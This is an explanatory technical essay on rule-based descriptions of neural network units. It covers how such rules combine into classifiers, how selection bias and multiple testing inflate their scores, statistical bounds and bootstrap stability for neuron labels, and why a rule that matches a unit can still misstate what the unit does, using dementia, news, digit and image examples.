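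The redescription of business news shows that rules can match well and still have low recall for a class. Its two rules match with J = 0.64 and together make no mistakes, but they find only 856 of the 30,000 business articles in the training data, or about 3%. A news archive could use them to label a few articles with confidence, but would need many other rules to find the rest.

The redescription that pairs units 21 and 2 with a dementia rating from 4 to 10 is closer to practical use, because a clinic can apply its input rule without a network. Both rules hold for 67 training patients, 63 of whom have Alzheimer's disease. With J = 0.75, about 89 patients satisfy at least one rule, so the rating alone has a precision of at least 63/89 ≈ 0.71 for Alzheimer's disease, compared with 0.94 for the two rules together.

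### Combining local classifiers

To label every input, a classifier needs several rules and a way to handle inputs that satisfy rules for different classes or no rule at all. *Subgroup Discovery with CN2-SD* (Lavrač, Kavšek and colleagues, 2004) describes how the older rule learner CN2 handles these inputs. CN2 can either put its rules in a fixed order and apply the first one that is true of an input, or let all applicable rules vote. In both cases, a default rule assigns a common class to inputs that no other rule covers.

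In the toy table, patient 6 satisfies both the memory rule for "impaired" and the activation rule that predicts "healthy" for activations of at most 0.8. Patient 6 is correctly classified as "impaired" if the memory rule comes first in the order, but misclassified as "healthy" if the activation rule does.

In a vote, each rule contributes the number of training examples it covers in each class. The memory rule covers five impaired patients and no healthy ones, and the activation rule covers two impaired and three healthy ones. For patient 6, the counts add up to 7 votes for "impaired" and 3 for "healthy", so the vote gives the correct class. Patient 5 satisfies neither rule. CN2's default rule would predict the most common class among the uncovered training examples, which is "healthy" because patient 5 is the only uncovered example. Together, the vote and the default rule classify nine of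 the ten patients correctly and misclassify only patient 7.

CN2-SD, Lavrač and colleagues' modified version, converts each rule's class counts to proportions and averages them. In their example, three rules match a large, flightless animal with two legs, feathers and a beak. Two rules for "bird" cover 13 and 20 birds and no elephants, and one rule for "elephant" covers 2 birds and 10 elephants. Adding the counts gives 35 to 10 in favour of "bird", and averaging the proportions gives 0.72 to 0.28.

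The two votes agree here, but they can differ when one rule covers many more patients than another. Suppose a large rule covers 60 healthy and 40 impaired patients, and a small rule covers 10 patients who are all impaired. Adding the counts gives 60 to 50 in favour of "healthy", while averaging the two rules' proportions gives 0.70 to 0.30 in favour of "impaired". ExItNeRdoM accepts rules that cover anything from 10 inputs to 80% of the data, so the choice of vote could change many predictions.

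Near-copies of a rule distort both kinds of vote. If the clinic had six copies of the activation rule instead of one, patient 6 would receive 17 votes for "impaired" and 18 for "healthy", and the averages would also favour "healthy", even though the copies would add no evidence. Since ExItNeRdoM can produce hundreds of thousands of redescriptions for one layer, someone has to remove near-copies before combining the votes.

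A set of rules that each score well can also leave most of a class uncovered. Lavrač and colleagues describe three rules that each cover a third of a class and nothing outside it. If the rules cover different thirds, together they classify the class perfectly. If they all cover the same third, two of them are redundant and the classifier misses two thirds of the class. Each rule has the same precision and recall in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires checking how much the rules overlap.

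Overlap between classes is a problem in the dementia data too. Mihelčić and colleagues select redescriptions separately for each diagnosis to explain the network's predictions. In one example, the input rule for Alzheimer's disease requires a rescaled value for the gene variant APOE4 between 0.29 and 4.88, along with two other conditions. The input rule for late cognitive impairment requires only an APOE4 value between −0.58 and 4.88, so every patient who satisfies the Alzheimer's rule also satisfies this one. The full redescriptions also contain conditions on the network's units, which could separate the two groups, but a clinic that used only the input rules would have to rank them or use a vote to choose a diagnosis. The example contains no rule for patients with a small memory concern because they are too rare in the data.

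A classifier can also abstain when no rule applies. The five redescriptions of objects in the table above cover about 17,500 of the 50,000 training images, or 35%, and more than 99% of their predictions are correct. A default rule that labelled all the remaining images "cat" would be right about roughly 5,000 of them, raising overall accuracy to about 45%. The five redescriptions are therefore useful only if there is another way to handle the other 65% of images, such as passing them to the network. Mihelčić and colleagues mention a method of this kind, Wang's Hybrid Rule Sets, which finds the part of the data where rules are nearly as accurate as a black-box model.

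### Good descriptions that predict poorly

Data miners have long searched for rules that describe a class without expecting them to predict it. In subgroup discovery, the aim is to find groups that are as large as possible and in which some property is unusually common. Lavrač and colleagues score a rule by its weighted relative accuracy:

WRAcc = p(rule) × (p(class | rule) − p(class))

The first factor is the share of inputs for which the rule is true. The second is the rule's precision minus the class's share of the dataset. The rule that is true of every patient scores zero here, although its Jaccard index was 0.75.

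A rule can have a positive score and still be wrong almost every time. Lavrač and colleagues applied CN2-SD to samples of British police records on traffic accidents. One rule for fatal accidents requires that only one vehicle was involved. It covers 15 fatal, 280 serious and 1,024 slight accidents, so its precision for fatal accidents is about 1%. The rule would be a very poor classifier, but the domain expert who reviewed the results found the pattern surprising enough to investigate further, having expected accidents with more vehicles to be more severe. None of the algorithms that Lavrač and colleagues tried on these data was noticeably more accurate than always predicting the most common severity.

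*Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery* (Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb, 2009) gives a less extreme example with 14 people, nine of whom approve of a proposal and five of whom disapprove. The rule "men disapprove" is wrong about three of the seven men, but it covers four of the five people who disapprove. The narrower rule "single men disapprove" is right about all three people it covers. If we predict approval for everyone else, the broad rule gives 10 correct predictions and the narrow one gives 12, compared with nine if we predict approval for everyone. The narrow rule is the better classifier, but a descriptive method may keep both because the broad one describes more of the people who disapprove.

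Different scores can also rank the same rules in opposite orders. Kralj Novak and colleagues discuss the growth rate, which divides the share of one group that satisfies a rule by the share of another group that does. A rule that is true of 10% of one group and 1% of the other has a growth rate of 10, so it ranks above a rule that is true of 70% and 10%, which has a growth rate of 7. If the groups are equally large, the first rule has a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.10, and the second has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.70. The Jaccard index reverses the ranking, with scores of 0.10 and 0.64, and so does weighted relative accuracy. The first rule could be used in a classifier that may abstain, but a classifier that has to find most of the group needs the second.

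Descriptive rules that are broad and have many exceptions can still predict well when combined into one classifier. Lavrač and colleagues compared CN2-SD with CN2 on 23 datasets, using cross-validation, which tests rules on examples that were not used to find them. The version of CN2-SD they recommend produced about 6 rules per dataset, compared with 18 for CN2, and each rule covered 49% of the examples on average, compared with 13% for CN2. CN2-SD had an average accuracy of 79.4% and CN2 had 81.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and CN2-SD was more accurate on 15 of the 23 datasets.

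This result is encouraging for mined neuron descriptions, but it doesn't transfer to them directly. CN2-SD uses the class labels in its search and gives more weight to examples that earlier rules have not covered, so its rules complement each other. ExItNeRdoM doesn't need the labels. Before its rules can vote on a class, someone has to use labelled data to count how many members of each class each rule covers, and then choose rules that complement each other.

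## Will a rule found on one dataset hold on new data?

A mining algorithm keeps the rules that score best on the data it searches. Some of these rules score well partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new inputs. This selection bias makes their scores on the mining data too high on average, even if the new inputs come from the same source.

Suppose an algorithm compares 1,000 rules for predicting a diagnosis, each of which would be right for 70% of patients in the long run. On a sample of 275 patients, a rule's accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the rules' errors are independent, the best of the 1,000 will be right for about 79% of the sample, and the best of 100,000 for about 82%, but either rule will be right for only about 70% of new patients. With a sample of 5,000 patients, the best of 100,000 rules would be right for only 73% of the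 sample. Similar rules tend to be wrong about the same patients, so a real search usually overestimates the best rule's accuracy by less than in this calculation.

In the experiment with three digit classifiers, ExItNeRdoM returned 100,043 redescriptions of 5,000 images. In the dementia experiment, it returned 295 redescriptions of 275 patients. The algorithm compared many more candidates than it returned. For example, each decision tree tries many thresholds on many variables before choosing its first condition.

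### Mining on the test set

Researchers usually fit a model to a training set and evaluate it on a separate test set. Mihelčić and colleagues did the reverse with their rules. They mined them on the data reserved for testing the network, then recomputed the Jaccard index on the data that had trained it. They wanted to avoid biases from the network's training and to keep the training set free for evaluating the rules. They publish both scores for 13 redescriptions:

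| Data | Main class | Support in the mining data | J on the mining data | J on the network's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Healthy | 72 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Dementia | Alzheimer's disease (dementia rating 4 to 10) | 24 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Dementia | Healthy or mild problems | 119 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Dementia | Alzheimer's disease (dementia rating 2.5 to 10) | 43 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Digits | 1 | 1,101 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
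| Digits | 3 | 621 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| News | Business | 57 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| News | Business (second redescription) | 59 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Objects | Automobile | 762 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Objects | Frog | 611 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Objects | Ship | 817 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Objects | Truck | 664 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Objects | Horse | 681 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The index falls for ten of the 13 redescriptions. On average, it falls by more than 0.2 for business news and by much less for digits, and it hardly changes for objects. The largest falls occur where the support is small, as we would expect from selection bias.

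About 65 articles (57 / 0.88) in the mining data satisfy at least one rule of the first business redescription. If someone had chosen this redescription beforehand and its true index were 0.64, the chance that 57 or more of the 65 articles would satisfy both rules would be less than 1 in 50,000. But ExItNeRdoM returned 18,235 redescriptions in this experiment and compared many more, so luck could account for much of the fall in this redescription's index. The network may also produce different activations for articles it has trained on. We can't tell from the published figures how much of the fall each of these explains.

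The rules were mined without the training set, but the network was trained on it. A network probably separates its training images more cleanly than new ones, which could explain why the index of the automobile redescription rises from 0.59 on the mining data to 0.67 on the training set. Selecting rules on the mining data can also inflate their scores there. A cleaner test would use a third dataset that was not used for mining or training.

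The published examples had to score above 0.6 on the training data, so the table could not include a redescription that fell from 0.80 to 0.50. The typical fall may be larger than the table shows. In the news experiment, 15,454 redescriptions had an index of at least 0.7 on the mining data, but only two met all the conditions for selection. Some of the others may have failed the conditions on support or class, so we can't tell how many failed because their index fell.

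The evidence for digits is more encouraging. The average index on the mining images was 0.48, and 24,490 of the 100,043 redescriptions had an index above 0.6 on the training images. So many would be unlikely to score that high if scores usually fell sharply outside the mining data.

### What the p-value tests

ExItNeRdoM also discards redescriptions with a p-value above 0.01. As in the toy example, the p-value comes from a binomial distribution, where the probability that an input satisfies all the rules is the product of the shares of the data that satisfy each rule. This tests whether the rules are independent. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) defines two events A and B as independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). They are equivalent if P(A and B) = P(A) = P(B). The rules of a redescription should be nearly equivalent, but a low p-value is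 only evidence that they are not independent.

Suppose two rules are each true of 500 out of 5,000 images. If they were independent, they would share about 50 images. The p-value drops below 0.01 once they share 68, when their Jaccard index is 68/932 ≈ 0.07. The minimum index of 0.3 would therefore exclude this pair despite its low p-value.

The p-value is more useful for broad rules, which can have a high index by chance. Hämäläinen and Webb report an extreme example of ranking rules without testing for dependence. On the benchmark dataset Covtype, a popular method ranked rules only by support and precision. Its top 197,183,686 rules were all negative dependencies, meaning the predicted outcome was less likely when the rule's condition was true.

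With four networks, the formula multiplies the shares of images that satisfy each rule, so it tests whether all four rules are independent of each other. Suppose each rule is true of 1,000 of the 5,000 images, two rules are identical, and the other two are unrelated to those or to each other. About 40 images satisfy all four rules, compared with 8 if all were independent. The p-value is below 10⁻¹⁴, even though only two of the networks have related rules. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a stricter test, which splits a set of conditions into two parts in every possible way and requires a significant positive dependence between the parts each time. This example would fail that test because each unrelated rule is independent of the other three.

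The number of tests also matters. Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, warns that searching through many patterns carries an extreme risk of finding some that fit by chance. Hämäläinen and Webb calculate that if 100,000 patterns are all spurious, about 5,000 will pass a test at the 0.05 level. At the 0.01 level used by ExItNeRdoM, about 1,000 would pass. Mihelčić and colleagues describe no correction for the number of candidates.

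Many of their redescriptions would pass a much stricter test. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 100,043 tests would lower it from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁷. The dementia redescription with J = 0.75 has a p-value of 7.85 × 10⁻¹³. We can calculate from the published figures that the first business redescription has a p-value below 10⁻⁹⁰. Those words and activations are clearly related, but the redescription's index still fell from 0.88 to 0.64, so even a tiny p-value doesn't mean that the index will stay high.

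### Correcting for the search

Dividing by 100,043 is still too lenient because the algorithm chose these redescriptions after seeing the data. A direct correction has to count every rule the search could have returned.

Suppose a clinical table has 33 variables, each recorded on a scale of 100 values. Each variable then has 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 possible ranges. There are 33 × 5,050 = 166,650 rules with one condition, and the number with five conditions is

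C(33, 5) × 5,050⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²³

If every rule had to meet a level of 0.05 divided by this number, many real patterns would fail. Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, reduces this problem by using different levels for different parts of the search space. In the version that Hämäläinen and Webb describe, rules with L conditions have to meet the level

α_L = α / (L_max × S_L)

Here α is the overall level, L_max is the largest number of conditions allowed, and S_L is the number of possible rules with L conditions. The test is less strict for simple rules because there are fewer of them.

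We can apply this to the dementia data with α = 0.05 and up to five conditions. If the 24 units have about seven bins each, there are 168 bins to pair with each input rule. The level for one condition is then 0.05 / (5 × 166,650 × 168) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The redescription of unit 9 passes, with a p-value below 10⁻¹¹. The redescription with J = 0.75 has five clinical conditions, so its level is about 10⁻²⁶ even if we ignore the choice of activation rule, and it fails with a p-value of 7.85 × 10⁻¹³. It may still be real, but the search was too large to confirm it on the same patients.

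Hold-out evaluation avoids most of this penalty. The analyst splits the data, searches one part in any way they like, and tests the selected patterns on the other part, so the correction has to count only those patterns. For the 295 dementia redescriptions, the significance level would be 0.05 / 295 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. However, each part contains fewer patients, and the result can depend on the split. Mihelčić and colleagues' rescoring resembles this method, but they report no significance tests on the second dataset and use it to select examples.

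The right correction also depends on how the rule will be used. Bonferroni's method limits the probability of accepting even one spurious pattern. Hämäläinen and Webb recommend this kind of control when false discoveries are intolerable, as with a new medical treatment. A rule that will diagnose patients on its own needs it too. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of spurious patterns among those accepted, which suits exploratory work. It may be enough for a pool of possible features if someone will test them again in another model.

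### How far a score can be from its true value

The accuracy of a redescription is the share of inputs on which its two rules are both true or both false. If someone chooses one redescription before seeing the n inputs used to measure its accuracy, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by r or more is at most 2 exp(−2nr²).

For N redescriptions, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most N times as large. Setting this probability to δ and solving for r gives

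r = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

With N = 100,000 and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2N/δ) is about 15.2. The error is then at most √(15.2 / 10,000) ≈ 0.04 for 5,000 inputs, and √(15.2 / 550) ≈ 0.17 for 275 inputs.

| Number of candidates | Largest error with 275 inputs | Largest error with 5,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 295 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 8 × 10²³ | 0.33 | 0.08 |

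The first three rows apply only if someone chooses the candidates before looking at the data. For mined rules, N must include every rule in the search space, because any of them could have fit the data by luck. The last row uses the number of five-condition rules from the clinical example. This N is far larger, but it appears inside a logarithm, so the limit only doubles. The number of possible redescriptions is larger still, because each input rule can be paired with many activation rules. These are worst-case limits, and most errors will be smaller.

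The Jaccard index is less certain than accuracy because it ignores inputs for which neither rule is true, so n in the formula becomes the number of inputs for which at least one rule is true. For the dementia redescription with J = 0.75, n is only 16. Even if someone had chosen this redescription before seeing the data, the limit would be √(3.69 / 32) ≈ 0.34, so the true index could be as low as 0.41.

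### Guarantees for descriptions of units

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) prove bounds of this kind for methods that label units with concepts. They compare labelling a unit to training in reverse, because we search for a human label that matches part of a network instead of a network that matches human labels.

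Their first theorem bounds the error in measuring how similar a unit f is to each concept in a finite set C of candidates. A method measures this similarity on a probing dataset, which is a sample of inputs used to study the unit. Let r(δ) be the error limit for a single concept at confidence 1 − δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured similarity of every concept in C is within r(δ/|C|) of its true value. When this holds, the true similarity of the highest-scoring concept is at most 2r(δ/|C|) below that of the best concept in C, because the method may overrate the chosen concept by up to r(δ/|C|) and underrate the best one by as much.

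The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the distribution of interest and that the set of concepts is finite. A fixed list of 1,198 concepts meets the second assumption. For accuracy on 5,000 images, r is then about 0.03, so the chosen concept is at most 0.07 worse than the best. For mined rules, C has to contain the whole search space.

Yan and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets to compare how quickly different scores approach their true values. Accuracy converged fastest. When the concept was rare, recall and AUROC converged much more slowly than precision and IoU. AUROC is the probability that a unit is more active on a random input with the concept than on one without it.

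Even a precise estimate of accuracy is of little use for rare concepts. Most inputs have neither the activation nor the concept, so accuracy barely distinguishes a terrible description from a moderate one. In Yan and colleagues' simulation with a rare concept, the unit is active on 5% of inputs and the concept occurs in 0.1%. The probabilities they chose give an accuracy of 0.95 and an IoU of 0.018. In their simulation with a more common concept, the accuracy is 0.96 and the IoU is 0.43.

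In another simulation, they chose the best of 1,000 concepts. The gap between the chosen concept and the truly best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts. They also labelled units of a real image classifier using between 100 and 50,000 images. One unit's label changed with the number of images, and its labels included "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python".

### Repeating the search on resampled data

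Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure how stable a label is. They draw inputs at random from the probing dataset, with replacement, until they have a new dataset of the same size. They repeat this 100 times and run the labelling method on each new dataset. Then they form a set of plausible labels by collecting the most frequent ones until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

They tested this on three image classifiers with Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, which labels units using a model that relates images to text. With CLIP-Dissect, the most frequent label was chosen in 51% to 67% of runs on average. With Network Dissection, it was chosen in 91% of runs for one classifier but 28% for another. A single run can therefore make a label seem more certain than it is.

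A second theorem gives a lower limit for the probability that the set contains the desired concept. It assumes that this concept is among the candidates and that its true similarity exceeds every other concept's by at least Δ. The theorem uses p, an upper limit on the probability that a single run picks the wrong concept. For accuracy, p works out as

p = 2|C| exp(−nΔ²/2)

With 1,198 concepts and 50,000 images, a lead of Δ = 0.02 gives p ≈ 0.11. With a lead of 0.01, the formula gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. Mined rules often have near-copies, such as "memory score at most 20" and "memory score at most 21", and the lead of one over the other is close to zero. The two ball-pit formulas described earlier had exactly the same score.

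A more serious problem is that the proof treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although all of them resample the same probing dataset. If two concepts coincide in that dataset by chance, they will coincide in most of the resamples too, so all 100 runs can produce the same mistake. The last line of the proof also has p and 1 − p swapped relative to the theorem. For p = 0.01 and a set that accounts for 95 of the 100 runs, the theorem gives a probability of 0.997 and the proof gives practically zero. The theorem's version would be a valid, conservative bound if the runs were independent. They are not, so the stated guarantee is unreliable, but the bootstrap is still a useful measure of stability.

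Anyone could apply the same procedure to mined rules, but it would take much longer. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time because the runs could share the recorded activations. With ExItNeRdoM, the search takes up the time, and it would have to be rerun for each resample. The experiment with four object classifiers took 14 days, so 100 repetitions would take nearly four years on the same server. The dementia data would be a more practical place to start.

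Yan and colleagues call a description faithful if its similarity to the unit is high over the whole data distribution. This extends what we have called a match with the unit from the sample to new inputs from the same source. It isn't faithfulness in our sense, because their theorems don't involve the unit's effect on the output. They give the example of a unit in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent lung opacity but actually responds to hospital-specific markings. If the markings and the opacity nearly always occur together, "lung opacity" can have a high true similarity to the unit, and the first theorem would support the wrong label.

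### When the new data come from somewhere else

None of these guarantees applies if the new inputs come from a different distribution. A rule can then fail even if its original score was exactly right.

A rule's precision and Jaccard index can change on new data just because the class is more or less common there. Suppose a rule is true of 80% of impaired people and 5% of healthy people. In a memory clinic with 500 impaired and 500 healthy patients, it matches 400 impaired patients and 25 healthy ones. Its precision is 400/425 ≈ 0.94 and its Jaccard index is 400/525 ≈ 0.76. In a general practice with 40 impaired and 960 healthy patients, it matches 32 impaired patients and 48 healthy ones. Its precision falls to 32/80 = 0.40 and its Jaccard index to 32/88 ≈ 0.36, although it is still true of 80% of impaired patients and 5% of healthy ones.

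Mihelčić and colleagues took the patients for both mining and training from the same Alzheimer's database, so we can't tell from their scores how the rules would do at another clinic. Checking whether an input rule still matches a unit would only require running the network on the new patients and comparing the activations with the rule, without any new diagnoses.

*Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) comes closest to such a test, although it concerns concept labels and not mined activation ranges. It uses background knowledge to label units and then evaluates the labels with pictures from Google Images. In one version of the experiment, the percentage of pictures that activated the unit was at least 94% for 11 of the 29 units, between 2% and 59% for six, and at most 1.4% for the other 12. A high percentage does not confirm a label, since a unit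 that is active for every picture would also reach 100%. But the low percentages suggest that many labels did not hold on the new pictures. A later paper on the same approach, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), concludes from a statistical analysis that it produces meaningful labels. Even if that is true of the approach in general, units differ enough that each label needs its own test on the new data.

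## Why can an accurate description be unfaithful?

A rule can match a unit on the mining data and on every later sample from the same source and still be wrong about what the unit does. A match shows only which inputs occur with which activations. What the unit responds to also depends on how its activation would change if someone altered the input, and its role in the network depends on how that activation affects later layers.

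### Four claims about a unit

The statement "unit 9 detects a dementia rating between 1 and 10" could mean any of four things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule matches the unit on this dataset. | The activation is in its range for nearly the same recorded patients for whom the rule is true. | A low Jaccard index on these patients |
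| The rule matches the unit on all relevant inputs. | The same holds for patients whom nobody has recorded yet. | A low Jaccard index on new patients |
| The rule names the property the unit responds to. | The activation changes when this property changes and everything else stays the same. | An activation that stays the same when only this property changes |
| The network uses the unit for that property. | The activation carries information about the property to the output. | An output that stays the same when someone changes the activation, alone or together with other units |

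Recorded data can settle the first claim, and a fresh sample can test the second. Testing the third requires inputs in which the property occurs without what usually accompanies it. Testing the fourth requires an intervention or an analysis of the weights.

Only the last two claims concern faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to separate faithfulness from other qualities they might want in an explanation. They also argue that a yes-or-no definition may be unrealistically strict, and they propose a graded one. A graded definition suits descriptions of units. If a unit's activation is 3x₁ + x₂, a rule that mentions only x₁ is incomplete but closer to the truth than one that mentions only x₂.

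Later papers use "faithful" for different claims in the table. Yan and colleagues use it for the claim about all relevant inputs. They mention a common practical criterion of the same kind, that a unit represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses an observational test to check whether, in a set of texts, a unit is active for exactly those that the description picks out. A separate intervention test checks whether the unit passes information about the concept on to the output. The paper needs both tests because a network can encode a concept in a unit without using that information to produce its output.

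*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), which groups a language model's internal states into concepts, tests faithfulness by removing a concept from the state that determines the prediction. If the model's confidence changes a lot, that is evidence that the model used the concept to make the prediction. The test doesn't check the concept's label, which could be misleading even if the group of states strongly affects the output.

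The same paper also uses three other language models to rank concepts by how well they fit a prediction. These models are given the text, the correct label, the predicted label and the words that make up each concept, but no information about the network's computation. Their rankings can therefore indicate whether a concept is a plausible reason for the prediction, but not whether it was the actual reason.

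### When the rule names the wrong property

We can turn the example of the X-ray unit that responds to hospital markings into a network with two inputs. Let x₁ be 1 if the image shows lung opacity and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the image carries a certain marking. The network has one hidden unit:

activation = 0 · x₁ + 1 · x₂

The output is "pneumonia" if the activation is above 0.5. The unit ignores the opacity completely.

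Suppose that opacity and marking each occur in half of a hospital's images and agree in 95% of them. Of 1,000 images, 475 have both, 475 have neither, 25 have only the opacity and 25 have only the marking. The rule "the image shows opacity" then matches the unit with a Jaccard index of

J = 475 / (475 + 25 + 25) ≈ 0.90

More generally, if two properties each occur in half the inputs and agree on a share a of them, then J = a / (2 − a). At a second hospital, the marking appears on half the images regardless of opacity, so the two properties agree half the time and J falls to 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33.

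More images from the first hospital would not reveal the problem. The correlation between opacity and marking is real there, so the rule would pass a significance test and keep its index of 0.90 on a hold-out set. The claim about all relevant inputs is true if those inputs come only from the first hospital, but the claim that the unit responds to opacity is false at both hospitals.

The 50 images in which the two properties disagree are evidence against that claim, because the unit follows the marking in all of them. The overall index would not show this, but an analyst who has recorded both properties can discover it by looking only at those images. An analyst who has recorded only the opacity sees 50 exceptions and might dismiss them as noise.

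If the marking and the opacity always occurred together, no recorded image could separate them. The analyst would have to make new images, for example by erasing the marking from an image and leaving the lungs unchanged.

### When the network does not need the unit

A rule can also accurately describe a unit that has no effect on the output. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units, u and v. Both units are 1 when x is true and 0 when x is false. The network outputs 1 if the weighted sum of u and v exceeds a threshold. The table compares three choices of weights and threshold.

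| Role of the units | Weights of u and v | Threshold | Output for true x, u set to 0 | Output for true x, v set to 0 | Output for true x, both set to 0 | Output for false x, u set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only v has an effect | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either unit is enough | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units are necessary | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, the three networks behave identically. In each, the output is 1 exactly when x is true, and the rule "x is true" matches u with a Jaccard index of 1 over all possible inputs. The rule also describes the property that u responds to. A method that uses only recorded activations and outputs therefore can't distinguish a unit with no influence from an indispensable one.

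When only v affects the output, u tracks the class perfectly but has an outgoing weight of zero. A weight of exactly zero is unlikely in a trained network, but a tiny weight would have nearly the same result. Training adjusts a unit's incoming weights according to the unit's effect on the output, so it would barely change the incoming weights of such a unit. The unit could still track the class if it receives activations from earlier units that do, because even a random mixture of those activations usually contains some information about the class.

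When either u or v alone can raise the sum above the threshold, setting u to 0 doesn't change the output because v is still sufficient. An analyst who switches off one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. But setting u to 1 when x is false does change the output, so u has an effect. A layer with 512 units and only ten classes to separate could easily contain such duplicates, which complicates experimental tests of whether the network uses a unit.

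### Faithful descriptions that classify badly

A faithful description can also give an inaccurate classifier. For the X-ray network, "The unit responds to the marking, and the network uses it to predict pneumonia" is faithful. Suppose, for simplicity, that patients have pneumonia exactly when their images show opacity. Predicting pneumonia whenever an image carries the marking is then right for 95% of images at the first hospital and 50% at the second. Predicting it from opacity is right for every image at both hospitals, though that rule is unfaithful to the network.

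A faithful description can also classify badly because the unit does only part of the work. Mihelčić and colleagues point out that some units in a redescription are active for several classes, and that only the combination singles out one of them. Their automobile and truck redescriptions contain a good example. In the first of the four networks, both activation rules have conditions on units 24 and 477:

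| Class | Range of unit 24 | Range of unit 477 | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.30 to 1.56 | 0.00 to 0.78 | Unit 273 between 0.57 and 3.18 |
| Truck | 0.45 to 1.73 | 0.60 to 2.55 | None |

Unit 24 has nearly the same range for automobiles and trucks, while unit 477 has low activations for automobiles and higher ones for trucks. Perhaps unit 24 responds to something automobiles and trucks share, and unit 477 helps to distinguish them. If unit 24 were in its range for all 5,000 automobiles and all 5,000 trucks in the training data, and for nothing else, "road vehicle" would describe it well. But as a classifier for automobiles, it would have a precision of only 0.5.

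### The business-news rule

The rule about "aspx", "wednesday" and "target" is a published case in which a close match has an uncertain meaning. Mihelčić and colleagues gave each word in an article a TF-IDF weight. This weight is higher if the word occurs often in the article and lower if it occurs in many other articles, and it is zero if the word is absent. The input rule has three conditions:

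- The weight of "aspx" is between 0.08 and 0.14.
- The weight of "wednesday" is between 0 and 0.08.
- The weight of "target" is between 0.08 and 0.13.

An article that satisfies the rule must contain "aspx" and "target", because their ranges start above zero. It doesn't have to contain "wednesday", because that word's range only excludes articles in which it has a high weight. But Mihelčić and colleagues write that the activations mostly occur together with all three words, and they list "wednesday" among the important attributes.

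The second business redescription suggests that "wednesday" hardly matters. Its input rule, which has no condition on "wednesday", is true if the weight of "target" is between 0.09 and 0.10, or if "aspx" and "target" are in the same ranges as above. The input and activation rules together pick out 862 training articles, compared with 856 for the first redescription, and the Jaccard index is slightly higher (0.67 instead of 0.64).

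This leaves "aspx" and "target". The articles come from AG News, a collection in which some texts contain leftover web code. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* reproduces two of its business articles, which include links to stock quotes at Reuters. The links contain "FullQuote.aspx?ticker=", then a company's stock code, then "target=/stocks/quickinfo/fullquote". Mihelčić and colleagues interpret "target" as a word for deadlines or goals, which would suit business news, but in these two articles it is part of a link.

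The two words have similar ranges, which fits this explanation, since a link of this kind contains each of them once. But two articles are too few to establish where the words come from in the other 854 or more. "Target" is also an ordinary word, as in a headline about Shell as a possible takeover target, which is among the first 100 training texts in Hugging Face's *ag news*, an online copy of the collection. Those 100 texts also contain remnants of web code, such as "#36;" in place of a dollar sign, but no "aspx". Links are a likely source of the combination, but confirming this would require a count over the whole collection, which has 120,000 training texts according to Hugging Face's *AG's News Corpus*.

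Even if all 856 articles contain such links, the units might not respond to them. There are at least two possibilities:

- The units respond to the link's text, and the network has learned that articles with such links are business news.
- The units respond to the way business journalists write about companies and shares, and the links merely tend to appear in the same articles.

The published figures fit both. About 1,340 training articles satisfy at least one of the two rules (856 / 0.64). Of these, 856 satisfy both rules and about 480 satisfy only one. Mihelčić and colleagues give the classes of the 856 articles, but not of the other 480.

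Articles with a link but a different topic would help decide between the two explanations. AG News may well contain some, because its science and technology class also includes Reuters stories about listed companies. One of the first 100 texts, for example, gives the stock codes of Texas Instruments and two other chip makers. The link itself probably matters if the units are in their ranges for technology stories with links, and probably doesn't if they are in their ranges only for business stories. A more direct test would be to delete the link from a business article, or add one to a sports article, and run the network again.

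The input rule could be a good classifier under either explanation, but we would expect the network to behave differently under each. If the network relies on links, it might misclassify a sports article that contains one, or become less certain about a business article without one.

### What the word list and the dataset leave out

Mihelčić and colleagues mined their rules from a table whose columns were 960 words, each found in at least 500 texts. The algorithm could combine these words, but the table had no columns for links, phrases, word order or article length. The mined rule therefore could not have included "the article contains a link to a stock quote". At most, it could have listed some of the words in the link.

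The choice of which of these words to list may also be arbitrary. If the text processing split the links at punctuation marks, "ticker" and "quickinfo" would occur in the same links as "aspx" and "target". A rule with "ticker" and "quickinfo" might then match about the same articles, and a reader would be more likely to recognise a stock-quote link. So a description of the same activations can sound like business language or like web code.

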